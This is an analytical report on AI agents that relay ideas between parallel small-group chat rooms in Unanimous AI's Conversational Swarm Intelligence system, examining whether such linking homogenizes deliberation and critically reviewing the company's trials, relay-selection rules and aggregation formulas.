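# AI agents that link parallel discussion groups, and whether they homogenize collective deliberation

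## What linking parallel groups means and what could be lost

Conversational Swarm Intelligence is a method for holding one large discussion in many small chat rooms, with an AI agent in each room that carries ideas to and from the others. In *Large-Scale Group Brainstorming and Deliberation Using Swarm Intelligence and Generative AI*, Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues report a test in which 75 people imagined that they worked for a company stuck with a large stock of traffic cones. They had 12 minutes to think of new products the cones could become and choose the best ones. The software divided them into about 15 rooms of five. Each person could talk only to the four others in the room and to its AI agent. Every 30 to 60 seconds the agents passed ideas between rooms, so people in one room could improve or reject a proposal from another.

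Unanimous AI, the company behind the system, calls these agents "conversational surrogates". This report calls them linking agents. Each linking agent follows the discussion in one room, passes that room's ideas to other rooms, and voices other rooms' ideas in its own. A relay is one idea passed from one room to another. Linking agents add no ideas of their own. The company uses a separate type, the contributor agent, to bring new facts or arguments into a room.

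### Why large groups split up, and what it costs them

Conversation gets worse as groups grow. If 75 people shared 12 minutes of speech equally, each would have under ten seconds, while five people would have more than two minutes each. Rosenberg (2025), in *Collective Superintelligence*, puts the best size for a thoughtful discussion at four to seven people. On this account, a discussion among 10 or 12 people has turned into a series of monologues, and above 15 to 20 people, one person is presenting to an audience.

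*Group Discussion as Interactive Dialogue or as Serial Monologue* (Fay, Garrod and Carletta, 2000) reports an experiment in which 150 students discussed a case of plagiarism for about 20 minutes in groups of five or ten. Before the discussion, each student ranked 13 issues by importance to the case. Afterwards, each ranked the same issues by what the group had said and agreed. In groups of five, people's later rankings agreed most with those of the members they had traded turns with, and the most talkative member had no special influence. In groups of ten, the most talkative member shaped everyone's view, and whom people had traded turns with made no difference. The study compared only groups of five and ten, and they spoke face to face, so it supports the general claim that discussion changes as groups grow better than it supports the exact limit of seven. In a text chat, everyone can type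 at once, so the shortage is of time to read rather than time to speak.

Splitting fixes this but isolates the rooms from one another. Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023), in *Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enables Rapid Group Insights*, point out that dividing 400 people into 80 rooms does not give you the combined intelligence of 400 people, because nothing one room learns can reach the rest. A decisive fact stays in the room that knows it, and only five people judge each idea. Forwarding the chat might not help much. When Fay and colleagues played recordings of the discussions to outsiders, the outsiders agreed less about what had happened in the small groups than in the large ones, apparently because people in small groups tailor what they say to their partners rather than to a wider audience. A person or a system therefore has to restate small-room talk for people who were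 not there.

### Searching and settling

A group working on a problem divides its effort between exploration, which means searching for new options, and exploitation, which means adopting and refining the best option so far. A family explores when it tries a new restaurant every Friday, and exploits when it goes back to its favourite and learns which dish to order. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a review of research on networks of people and AI agents, argues that much of the debate over good and bad networks is really about whether a task rewards exploration or exploitation. Premature convergence happens when a group starts exploiting too soon and settles on one option before it has found or heard better ones.

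How much harm that does depends on the problem. In a smooth problem, every small improvement leads toward the same best answer, as when someone calls out "warmer" or "colder" while you hunt for a hidden object. A rugged problem has many fairly good answers that small changes cannot improve. A cook who adjusts a soup one pinch at a time may end up with an excellent soup but will never make a cake, even if the guests would have preferred one. Coming up with a product that uses a pile of traffic cones is probably a rugged problem.

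Hemmatian and colleagues define a network's efficiency as roughly the inverse of the average number of steps an idea needs to get from one member to another. If 15 rooms form a ring and each passes ideas only to its two neighbours, an idea needs four steps on average and seven to reach the farthest rooms. In the traffic-cone test, the agents could pass an idea from any room to any other in one step, which makes that network four times as efficient as the ring. Hemmatian and colleagues read the research as showing that efficient networks do best on smooth problems, because a good answer soon reaches everybody, while sparser networks do better on rugged problems, because distant members go on working on different answers.

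A group has to converge to make a decision. The company with the cones cannot launch every product anyone thought of, and a group that never settles has wasted its search. But a group that converges in the second minute loses every option it has not yet thought of. Smaldino et al. (2023), in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, draw a general rule from several families of models: anything that prolongs the variety of solutions while a group works toward consensus improves the solution it finally reaches. Stubborn members, noisy messages or a sparse network can all have this effect. The rule comes from models, and in a real group with a deadline, prolonging variety leaves less time to settle. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, offers a practical version, in which the people running an AI-supported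 deliberation give more weight to diversity in the early rounds and to endorsement in the last ones. In the 12-minute session, the rooms had to search and settle within the same few minutes, and with relays going out every minute or less, they had little time to work alone.

### What "homogenize" can mean

People who worry that AI agents homogenize a discussion may have different changes in mind, and a group can undergo one without the others.

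The worry may be that the group considers fewer distinct options. This can be measured by counting the options after merging those that amount to the same thing, but it is hard to decide which ones to merge. A cone-shaped lamp and a lampshade made from a cone might be one idea or two. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an automated version of the count. Software turns each idea into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The cosine similarity of two embeddings measures how nearly they point the same way, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. Ideas that score above 0.80 are linked, and each cluster of linked ideas counts as one concept. On this measure, a pool of 990 ideas from people scored 98.8% unique concepts, higher than nearly every pool produced by language models. Because the result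 depends on the software and the cut-off, the paper relies mainly on sorting ideas into categories and uses the embedding count as a check.

People's positions can also converge while the list of options stays the same length. Suppose each participant rates a proposal from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), before and after the discussion. The fall in the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, measures how much they have converged. Five people at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.35. If everyone except the person at 0.5 moves a quarter-point toward the middle, it drops to 0.16. This measure can miss a lot of movement, since it doesn't change when two people persuade each other and swap sides. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of how opinions change in deliberation, suggests that people take up well-reasoned arguments selectively and that opinions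 then reorganize in ways that standard measures of polarization may miss. Convergence isn't always a fault, because people who learn the same true fact should move the same way.

Groups could also lose variety in the reasons people give and the words they use to give them. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) describes how essays written with AI help may become more alike in their claims, themes, examples or phrasing. The usual measure is mean pairwise cosine similarity, which is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair of texts. A rise in this average is taken to mean that the texts have become more alike.

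That last step is less reliable than it looks, because similarity scores can also rise with text length. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined an earlier finding of Liu's, based on about six million Reddit comments, that conservative users had started to sound more alike after late 2022. Their similarity score had risen by 0.0081 above its trend. Liu and Shu then cut one fixed set of comments to different lengths and found that going from 10 words to 150 raised the score from 0.904 to 0.968, about eight times as much, even though the writers and topics stayed the same. Replacing each comment with a random one of similar length reproduced 81% of the gap between conservatives and liberals that the earlier finding rested on. The effect depends on the embedding software, and one of the three programs they tried showed almost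 no length effect. Comparing only texts of similar length removes most of the problem. This would matter a good deal in linked rooms, because an agent's restatement of an idea may well be longer or shorter than what a person would type.

*Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) notes that embedding measures cannot tell different words for the same idea from different ideas. Similarity at matched length is therefore a fair measure of how alike the texts are, but to find out whether people's reasons have narrowed, a reader has to list the distinct reasons and count them.

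### Sixty ideas in fifteen rooms

Suppose 15 rooms each come up with four ideas, and no two rooms share an idea, so there are 60 in total. Within-room diversity, the variety of ideas inside one room, is four. Between-room diversity, how much the rooms differ from one another, is at its maximum. If the linking agents then pass every idea to every room, within-room diversity rises to 60, but between-room diversity falls to zero because every room now has the same ideas.

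Full sharing would require each room to receive 56 ideas, but 12 minutes with one relay every 30 to 60 seconds allows only 12 to 24. At the faster pace, if each room receives 24 ideas drawn at random from the other rooms, it ends up with 28, and any two rooms have about 13 in common. If the agents instead send the same 24 popular ideas to every room, a room that thought of none of them still ends up with 28, but it shares 24 with any other such room.

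| | Ideas one room knows | Ideas two rooms have in common | Share of the two rooms' ideas that only one of them knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No linking | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 24 relays per room, drawn at random | 28 | about 13 | about 70% |
| The same 24 ideas sent to every room | 28 | 24 | 25% |
| Full sharing | 60 | 60 | 0% |

The two middle rows have the same number of relays and the same number of ideas gained per room. They differ only in which ideas are relayed, and that determines whether two rooms still have mostly different things to discuss.

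The population holds the same 60 ideas throughout, so any loss comes from what the rooms do next. Rooms that start from different ideas will tend to develop them in different directions, so giving all 15 the same list, and perhaps the same favourite, may lead them to develop the same thing. However, a room that knows all 60 ideas can combine two that no unlinked room would have had together.

Other experiments also found that people can gain ideas or information while their thinking becomes more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT each had more ideas, but the group's ideas grew more alike because the model gave different users similar suggestions. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) describes an experiment without AI that varied who could communicate with whom in networks of 16 people.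 Dense clustering, where a person's contacts are also in contact with one another, led members to find more diverse information but propose less diverse theories about it.

### Two expectations

Rosenberg expects linked rooms to protect variety. In any single conversation, the first idea voiced can set the direction for everybody. Fourteen rooms produce 14 first ideas, and each has to gain support in its own room and then compete with ideas from the others. A forceful or senior speaker can directly sway only a handful of people. The strongest ideas should therefore spread fastest and the weak ones fade. The software also relays ideas that are likely to challenge the receiving room, which ought to slow any drift toward sameness. This is a good argument against putting everyone in one big chat room, but it supports linking less clearly, because 14 unlinked rooms would also have 14 first ideas.

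Network research gives a reason to expect that linking groups could hurt their results in the long run. In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, Lazer and Friedman simulated groups in which the less successful members copied the more successful. On complex problems, a network that spread information faster did better in the short run but worse in the long run, because a slower network searched more thoroughly before everyone agreed. Zaghouani takes a similar lesson from Centola's *The network science of collective intelligence* (2022), that dense networks speed up agreement but may suppress alternatives. A system in which any room can reach any other within a minute closely resembles Lazer and Friedman's faster network. Hemmatian and colleagues conjecture that an AI broker between separate groups would spread ideas faster while distorting them and making them more alike.

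The researchers do not all agree, though. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) describes an experiment by Mason and Watts in which networks with shorter paths earned more, even on complex problems. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) offers one way to reconcile these results. In its model, poorly connected networks do better when members mostly copy each other's solutions, and highly connected ones do better when members mostly work together on solutions that none of them would reach alone. Five people in a linked room who hear a stranger's idea from an agent can adopt it and stop looking, or they can take it apart and make something new from it. Which they usually do matters more to the dispute than the number of rooms.

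## How the existing system passes ideas between rooms

Software determines what those five people hear from other rooms and when, and Unanimous AI has changed it a good deal since 2023. The company sells Conversational Swarm Intelligence under the name Hyperchat AI and runs it on Thinkscape, a website that can hold up to 400 people at once, according to *Hyperchat and Hypervideo* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2025). Thinkscape now also offers contributor agents, according to Unanimous AI (2026). The company keeps them separate from the linking agents so that participants can tell which ideas came from people in other rooms and which came from an AI.

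### How a relay works

A relay starts when software sends a block of a room's chat to a language model. *Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enables Rapid Group Insights* describes a 2023 test of this process with 81 Republican voters in 15 rooms. The model looked for new suggestions, reasons for or against earlier suggestions, and signs of how strongly each speaker felt. A linking agent then posted a first-person summary in a neighbouring room's chat.

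Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the current version in *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups*. They tested it with groups of 25 to 30 basketball fans, who had about five minutes per game to predict which team would do better than the bookmakers' margin implied. Each relay carried an "insight", the company's term for an answer, one or more reasons for or against it, and a confidence level that the software inferred from the conversation. If a room was discussing whether Minnesota would beat Portland by more than five points, an insight might be that Minnesota would not, because its best scorer looked tired, and that the people who thought so were fairly sure.

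The receiving room's agent rephrases the insight in words that convey how strongly the other room felt. Unanimous AI's *Methods and systems for hyperchat conversations among large networked populations*, a patent that goes back to a March 2023 filing, describes an agent that waits for a pause in the conversation and can then phrase the message in three ways. It can announce that it represents another group and list that group's points. It can speak as a participant, for example by saying "Having listened to some other users, I would argue". Or it can give the opinion as its own, with no sign that it came from elsewhere. With this last phrasing, people cannot tell whether the opinion is one stranger's hunch or the settled view of a whole room, so they cannot give it the right weight. In the voter and basketball studies, however, the researchers explained the agent's job beforehand, so participants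 knew that its ideas came from other rooms.

Most of what people type stays in their room. In the patent's main example, the language model condenses each minute of talk into its most important points and ranks them by how strongly the room holds them. *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study* (Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann, 2023) reports a trial in which 241 people estimated the number of gumballs in a jar and the agents passed on each room's top choices and top reasons. A suggestion that nobody else in the room picks up will probably go no further. This filter limits the influence of forceful talkers, but an odd idea may also be lost because its own room didn't see the point of it, when another room would have.

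### Choosing what each room hears

In the 2023 tests, an idea went to the room next door. Later versions have a central program, the matching engine, that chooses an idea for each room. In the traffic-cone study, Rosenberg and colleagues had it check which rooms had something new to pass on and which had gone long enough without a relay to be ready for another. The engine then looked for the available idea that would most challenge each waiting room, given what that room had discussed so far.

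By the time of the basketball study, the engine recorded every insight that had come up in each room, whether from a member or an agent. It also tracked which answer the room currently favoured. Of the insights the room had not yet heard, it picked the one most likely to challenge that answer.

*Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in a Real-world Forecasting Task* (Schumann, Rosenberg et al., 2025) gives the example of a room that firmly expects the Los Angeles Dodgers to win a baseball game. Suppose the other rooms have raised three points: the Dodgers have the better starting pitcher, they hit well at home, and two of their relief pitchers are injured. The room has already discussed the starting pitcher, so the engine drops that point. The point about hitting is new but supports the room's view, so the engine sends the point about the injuries instead.

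The company prefers challenges partly because they may change minds and partly because people reveal much more about how firmly they hold a view when they have to defend it than when they simply agree with one another. The rule therefore also helps the system measure confidence, which it needs for its final answer. When a room objects to an idea, its objections go into the pool too, so they can follow the idea from room to room. Schumann and colleagues add that the arguments with the most impact spread fastest, while those with little impact spread slowly.

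Rosenberg and colleagues explain the rule in words and give no formula for how much an insight challenges a room. That makes it hard to know whether the engine would prefer a strong argument against a room's favourite or a weak argument for something nobody there has considered. The rule also suits two-sided questions better than open ones. The opposite of "the Dodgers will win" is obvious, but a lamp made from a traffic cone has no opposite. The engine could challenge a room that likes lamps with an argument that lamps won't sell or with a different product, and only the different product would give the room another option.

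### Turning talk into an answer

A language model reads what each person types during these discussions and estimates which answers that person supports and how strongly. A formula combines the estimates, without anyone casting a vote.

In the voter study, participants had six minutes to decide which of six candidates the American public would support most. The software called GPT-3.5 after every five messages in a room, or within 15 seconds of a new one. GPT-3.5 scored each person's view of each candidate from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favour), with 0 for any candidate the person never mentioned. The candidate with the highest average score across all 81 people won.

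Because silence counts as zero, this rule favours answers that many people talk about. If five people in one room each give a candidate +3 and the other 76 people never mention the candidate, the average is 15 divided by 81, or 0.19. A candidate whom 40 people like mildly, at +1 each, averages 0.49 and wins. An idea strongly supported in only one room therefore has little chance unless the agents carry it to other rooms.

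The gumball trial used a weighted average instead. Participants chose among ten possible numbers, and the software averaged those numbers, weighting each by the support it inferred. This produces an answer whether or not people agree. If half the support went to 400 gumballs and half to 800, the group's estimate would be 600, which nobody had chosen.

The basketball study combined the two approaches. Each group chose among four options: to risk 10 or 20 points on Team A, or 10 or 20 points on Team B. The software divided each person's support among the options so that it added up to 100%, and then took averages over the whole group. If *w* stands for an option's share of the group's support, the forecast was

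forecast = (−2 × *w* for A at 20 points) + (−1 × *w* for A at 10) + (1 × *w* for B at 10) + (2 × *w* for B at 20)

A result below −0.08 was a pick for Team A, and a result above +0.08 was a pick for Team B. Anything in between was a toss-up, as in six of the 56 games. Because the 20-point options count double, a confident minority can beat a lukewarm majority. If 55% of the support goes to A at 10 points, 10% to B at 10 and 35% to B at 20, the forecast is −0.55 + 0.10 + 0.70, or 0.25, so the group picks Team B even though most of the support is for Team A. The double weighting makes sense if confident people tend to know more, but it also means that someone who hedges out of politeness counts for less than someone who never hedges. Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) score each room on a similar scale, from −2 to +2, in their study of contributor agents, *Evaluating the Participation of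 Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*.

Participants in the basketball study could see the average while they talked, unlike those in the gumball trial. A graph showed how much support each of the four options had, with a dotted line at the current average, so people could tell their room that the group was leaning too far one way. At first the graph covered only a person's own room, then that room and one or two others, and finally everybody. Rosenberg and colleagues intend this gradual widening to limit social influence while people are still forming their views.

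### From a ring to full connection

The company took its idea for linking rooms from schools of fish. Each fish reacts only to the fish close to it, but the neighbourhoods overlap, so a turn that starts at one edge can spread through thousands of fish. People can't follow two conversations at once, so linking agents provide the overlap instead. In the patent's main design, the rooms form a ring in which each room passes its own summary to the next, and the last room passes to the first. The agents in the gumball trial likewise passed ideas from each of the 47 rooms to a neighbouring room.

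In a ring, most rooms are far apart. If ideas travel in only one direction around the 47 rooms, the farthest room is 46 passes away and the average distance is 23.5. If they travel in both directions, the farthest room is 23 passes away and the average is 12. When ideas can go directly from any room to any other, the distance is always one pass.

| Rooms | One-way ring | Two-way ring | Full connection |
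|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 47 | 23.5 | 12 | 1 |
| 80 | 40 | about 20 | 1 |

*Average number of passes an idea needs to get from one room to another*

The gumball discussion lasted four minutes. If the agents relayed ideas once a minute, as in the patent's example, an idea could make at most four passes, reaching four of the other 46 rooms in a one-way ring or eight in a two-way ring. The patent's example, in which 800 football fans in 80 rooms predict the winner of the Super Bowl, allows about eight relays, which would take an idea a tenth of the way round. In a short session, a large ring therefore connects each room to only a few others and leaves distant rooms almost independent. The patent lists several ways to spread ideas faster, including adding links across the ring, adding random links, reshuffling the order of the rooms between rounds, and sending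 every room a summary of all the rooms.

The rooms were fully connected by the time of the traffic-cone study. Rosenberg and colleagues call this a "hyperswarm" and regard it as an improvement on fish schools, because an idea no longer has to pass through every neighbour on the way. An idea can now reach every room directly, but each room still receives one relay at a time, so ideas compete for a limited number of relays. Who hears an idea now depends on the matching engine rather than on where the idea started, as it did in the ring. The engine could send one idea to all 14 other rooms within a minute, or send each room a different one.

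Full connection makes the most difference when there are many rooms. Schumann and colleagues' baseball groups had five rooms and their basketball groups had five or six. In a two-way ring of five rooms, an idea needs only 1.5 passes on average to reach another room, so full connection can't have sped those discussions up much. A session with 47 rooms would be a far better test of how full connection affects the variety of ideas.

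The company has designed groups of groups for discussions among thousands of people, with a matching engine at each level. An idea would presumably have to do well in its own cluster of rooms before spreading further, which might let distant clusters stay different for longer. Rosenberg also describes discussions held in batches, in which a second group of 100 people meets later and hears the first group's ideas from an extra agent in each room. The second group cannot influence the first, which has already finished. Rosenberg recommends a large first batch so that a few early opinions do not steer later participants.

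### Which features protect variety and which speed agreement

The small rooms protect variety because each starts with its own idea. The widening display also protects it, since people spend the first part of the discussion without knowing what the whole group favours. The preference for challenges helps too, at least inside a room, because members hear a case against their favourite before they settle on it.

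Other features favor agreement. When every room is connected to every other and ideas are relayed often, all the rooms hear the same things sooner. The live average shows people which answer is ahead, and arguments that are more persuasive in one room are likely to reach more rooms. The patent also describes a version that ends the discussion once agreement between rooms passes a set level, although the voter, gumball, traffic-cone and sports studies all ran for fixed times. Sending every room the patent's summary of all the rooms has the same effect as sending everyone one list of popular ideas.

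The preference for challenges raises within-room diversity but lowers between-room diversity. Suppose three rooms expect the Dodgers to win a game and three expect them to lose. The engine sends the first three the case against the Dodgers and the other three the case for them. Each room now knows both cases, so it has a wider range of ideas, but the rooms differ less from one another. Sending only new material has the same effect over time, because each relay fills a gap in what a room knows, and those gaps were what made the rooms different.

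That is probably a good trade for a forecast, because a room that has heard both sides ought to judge better. It is less clearly good for a rugged problem, where it helps if rooms work on different ideas for a while. The company already designed the support display to start narrow and widen later, and it could do the same with relays by holding them back for the first few minutes. This would be close to Zaghouani's advice to favour diversity early and agreement late, though a five-minute discussion leaves little time for such a delay.

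The rule also fails if every room favours the same answer and nobody has argued against it. The engine then has no counterargument to send, because linking agents add no ideas of their own. A group most needs a challenge in this situation, which is one argument for having contributor agents.

### Other systems that connect groups

Thinkscape appears to be the only published system in which AI agents carry ideas between rooms while the people in both are still talking. *Orchestrate an AI powered cross device system to enhance group cohesion* (Rayan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes the most similar system, Orchestrate, which is designed for workshops. It connects people's own devices with shared screens in the room, and generative AI suggests topics based on participants' interests and the conversation so far. Each table discusses a theme drawn from ideas the participants submitted. Volunteers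 take notes and people from other groups give feedback later, so ideas move between tables mostly through people, after each table has had time to work alone.

Other systems use AI to write statements that a whole group could accept. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that writes many possible group statements, predicts how each participant would rank them, and uses those rankings in a simulated election to choose one or a few to return. *Beyond Moderation* tests Dynamic Deliberation, in which an AI writes consensus statements for participants to vote on during the discussion.

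These systems give everybody the same text, chosen for its broad appeal. Thinkscape's matching engine sends different messages to different rooms and chooses them to provoke disagreement. A single relayed message should therefore do less to make people think alike than a single consensus statement, though people in each room receive many relayed messages.

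## Trials of linked rooms with human participants

Between 2023 and 2026, Unanimous AI published nine trials in which linking agents connected rooms of people and no contributor agents took part. Most compared the linked rooms with one large chat, individuals working alone, or betting odds. None compared them with the same rooms left unlinked, so none can directly show the effect of the links.

| Trial | People per session | Comparison |
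|---|---|---|
| Pilot at Carnegie Mellon (2023) | 25 | One large chat |
| Risks of AI (2023) | 48 | One large chat |
| Republican candidates (2023) | 81 | None |
| Gumballs in a jar (2023) | 241 | The same people's private estimates, and GPT-4 |
| Raven's matrices (2024) | about 35 | 35 other people working alone, and simulated votes among them |
| Fantasy football (2024) | 25 to 30 | The same people's private choices |
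| Brainstorming (2025) | 75 | One large chat |
| Baseball (2025) | about 24 | Betting odds |
| Basketball (2026) | 25 to 30 | Betting odds, private forecasts and a prediction market |

### Linked rooms against one large chat

The earliest trials measured how much people said. *Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enables Rapid Group Insights* describes the pilot, in which people in linked rooms made 30% more contributions than people in a standard chat room, and the amount each person contributed varied 7.2% less. *Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enhances Groupwise Deliberation* (2023) describes a trial in which 48 people wrote 51% more in the linked rooms, and the gap between the most and least talkative people was 37% smaller. A large majority preferred the linked rooms.

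Balanced participation matters for variety, because a group can't consider an idea that a quiet member never voiced. But these figures measure the amount of text, and much of the extra text could be people agreeing with one another. Small rooms may also explain most of the gain, since it is easier to speak up among five people than among 48, whether or not an agent is there. People probably read much less in the linked rooms. If the 48 people split into rooms of about five, each would see roughly 16% as much human text as in the large chat, even after the 51% increase. That makes the conversation easier to follow, but people then depend on the agents for everything said in other rooms.

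The brainstorming trial came closest to testing whether linking affects the variety of ideas. Two groups of 75 did both the traffic cone task and a second task, finding new uses for toilet plungers. One group used a single large chat for the cones and linked rooms for the plungers, and the other did the reverse, so neither the order nor the object could favour one method. In 147 surveys afterwards, participants preferred the linked rooms on all seven questions, by majorities of 66% to 88%, and 75% preferred them overall. Every result passed a significance threshold that Rosenberg and colleagues had made stricter to account for asking seven questions.

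That is good evidence that people prefer linked rooms to a chat with 74 other people. However, the researchers did not count the ideas or rate their originality. Carnegie Mellon University, where three of the study's six authors work, lists among the findings that participants thought linked rooms were better at producing high-quality answers. Participants were poorly placed to judge this, because they could see every idea in the large chat but only what their own room said and its agent relayed in the linked rooms. Someone in a lively room might well think the whole group had done well.

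The researchers could still answer the question, because the software stores every idea with the arguments for and against it. They could count the distinct ideas and ask outsiders to rate them without knowing which method produced them. But this would only compare linked rooms with a crowded chat, and 15 separate rooms might do better than both.

### Linked rooms against people working alone

The gumball trial was the first to test whether linked rooms give better answers. Rosenberg and colleagues compared the linked rooms' estimate with private estimates that the same 241 people made from a photograph of the jar. Judging from the errors they report, the jar held about 659 gumballs. The average person was off by 361, or 55%. GPT-4, using the same photograph, was off by 279, or 42%. The average of all the private estimates was off by 163, or 25%, and the linked rooms' estimate was off by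 82, or 12%.

The linked rooms halved the error of the survey average, an encouraging first result, but it comes from one jar and one discussion. The researchers' significance test compares the linked estimate with individual guesses, so it doesn't show whether linked rooms would beat the survey average on another jar. The survey also counted everyone equally, while the discussion's average gave more weight to guesses held with more conviction. A survey that asked people how sure they were might have closed some of the gap. Separate rooms might have closed more of it, since Navajas and colleagues found that averaging the conclusions of a few separate debates can beat averaging a large crowd of individuals.

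*Towards Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) used a harder and longer test, Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. The test has 36 visual puzzles, each showing a pattern with one piece missing and eight options for filling it. Groups of about 35 people, split into seven rooms of five, had up to four minutes for each puzzle and got 80.5% right. Another 35 people, who took the test alone, averaged 45.7%. On the harder half of the puzzles, the groups got 70.1% right and the individuals 29.5%.

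The researchers convert these scores into an "effective IQ". Individual scores had a standard deviation of 18.6 points, and IQ tests set the average at 100 and each standard deviation at 15, so the groups come out at

100 + 15 × (80.5 − 45.7) / 18.6 = 128

The groups' IQ score of 128 is in the 97th percentile of individual test-takers, but it does not mean that a group had the abilities of a person with that IQ. Two people sharing answers would also score higher on this measure than either would alone, because each would know some answers that the other didn't.

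The gain could have come from splitting people into rooms and combining the rooms' answers, or from the agents passing ideas between rooms. To separate these effects, the researchers simulated the split without the agents. A computer drew people at random from those who had taken the test alone, placed them in six imaginary rooms of five or six, and took the most popular answer in each room. The most popular answer among the rooms became the group's answer. Over 10,000 repetitions, the simulated groups averaged 64.1%, compared with 80.5% for the linked groups.

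But the simulated people never talked to one another. The gap of 16 points therefore includes everything that happens when five people discuss a puzzle, as well as anything the links contributed. Discussion alone could be worth a lot on Raven's puzzles, because someone who sees the pattern can usually point it out to the others. Take a puzzle that 29.5% of people get right alone, the average for the harder half. The chance that at least one person in a room of five would get it right is

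1 − (1 − 0.295)⁵ = 0.83

With eight options, about a third of those right answers are probably lucky guesses. Excluding them lowers the chance that a five-person room includes someone who knows the answer to about 66%. If that person always convinces the other four, about two-thirds of unlinked rooms would solve the puzzle, and a vote among seven such rooms would usually pick the right answer. Unlinked rooms might then match the linked groups' 70.1%. If discussion within a room has no effect, the links account for the whole gain. The published data are consistent with either case.

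The comparison also has smaller weaknesses. Rosenberg and colleagues do not report how many groups took the test, and people paid a small fee to answer a long set of puzzles alone may give up sooner than people working with others. The researchers did remove those who seemed to be guessing or cheating.

In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations*, Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024) gave football fans a problem with trade-offs. Each week for 11 weeks, 25 to 30 fans picked players for a fantasy team, which scores points based on how its players perform in real games. They had to fill five positions from five candidates each without going over a budget, so an expensive quarterback meant a cheaper running back. Each person first chose a team alone, then the group discussed each position for four minutes in linked rooms.

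The linked groups' teams averaged 86.8 points, against 77.2 for the median person working alone, and beat the median person in 8 of the 11 weeks. The researchers also built a team each week from the most popular private choices, which averaged 74.2 points. This team was a weak comparison because voting on each position separately ignores how the choices fit together. The median person is a better comparison, but participants had already worked through the problem once before the discussion, and a second attempt might have improved their teams even without any talk.

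After discussion, the linked group chose the private survey's most popular player in 40 of the 55 positions. In the other 15, the group's player outscored the survey's favorite 13 times. You would expect this pattern if a few people knew something useful, such as which player was carrying an injury, and the rest listened. The results don't show whether the rest learned it from people in their own room or from an agent.

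### Linked rooms against the betting odds

Betting odds are a much harder benchmark to beat than a survey, because bookmakers lose money if their odds are badly wrong. Schumann and colleagues gave groups of about 24 baseball fans five minutes per game to predict the winners of 59 games over eight weeks. Their main result is that 21 of the 27 predictions that the system rated as high-confidence were right, or 78%. The odds implied that the teams picked in those 27 games would win 57% of the time.

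The groups got 13 of the other 32 predictions right, or 41%, when the odds implied 53%. Over all 59 games, they were right 34 times, or 58%, against about 55% implied by the odds. That is fewer than two extra correct predictions, and a result at least that good would happen by chance more than a third of the time.

The uncertain predictions did 12 points worse than the odds. If the groups had real insight into some games and none into the others, these predictions should have done about as well as the odds. The shortfall makes it more likely that luck helped the confident predictions and hurt the uncertain ones. Schumann and colleagues could fairly reply that a forecaster who knows when to be confident is still useful, because a bettor could ignore the uncertain predictions. The researchers narrowed the results further, to 16 high-confidence predictions from discussions with an above-average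 amount of talk, and 14 of these (88%) were right.

In the basketball study, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups got 31 of 50 games right (62%), leaving out six toss-ups. Guessing would get about half right, because bookmakers set their margin so that either side should win about half the time. The chance of getting at least 31 right by guessing is 5.9%, just above the usual 5% threshold. A test that also allowed for unusually bad results would give about 12%.

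The researchers also report 68% accuracy (26 of 38 games) after excluding the 12 games with the least talk, of which the groups predicted only 5 correctly. It makes sense that a group with little to say about a game would predict it poorly, but a gap at least this wide between the quiet games and the rest would arise by chance about one time in six. The baseball study also used a different cut-off, keeping only discussions with above-average talk. When researchers can choose a cut-off after seeing the results, some choices will look good by luck. The next study could test the idea properly by fixing the cut-off before the first game.

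The confidence pattern from baseball would also have been worth checking. The 10- and 20-point options were meant to separate confident forecasts from hesitant ones, but Rosenberg and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the confident forecasts. They break down their results by favourites and underdogs and by amount of talk.

The study did improve on the baseball trial by recording each person's private prediction beforehand. Forty-three people took part in at least 12 forecasts each, and their private predictions were right 52% of the time on average. The groups beat 36 of the 43. The researchers also compared the groups with Polymarket, a website where thousands of people bet on events, which picked the right side 54.8% of the time. For this comparison they used the groups' 68% rather than the 62% for all 50 games, and even so the difference fell just short of the usual threshold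 for statistical significance (p = 0.062). Unanimous AI nevertheless lists the paper in its *Publications* under a title that includes the claim that the method "beats Polymarket".

### How opinions moved during the discussions

A change in accuracy doesn't show whether people started to think alike. The study of Republican voters has no comparison group, but it reports how many people favoured each candidate at the start and the end. About 60 of the 81 participants favoured Ron DeSantis at the start, and 55 did six minutes later. Vivek Ramaswamy finished with 10 supporters, Nikki Haley with 7 and Mike Pence with 6.

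The group ended slightly more divided than it began, which is some evidence against the fear that people in linked rooms rush to agree. The evidence is weak because three-quarters of the participants already agreed at the start, which left little room for more agreement. The trial also used early relays between neighbouring rooms, and most rooms were too far apart for much to pass between them in six minutes. The software inferred people's preferences from what they typed, so its estimates for the first minute or two rest on very few messages.

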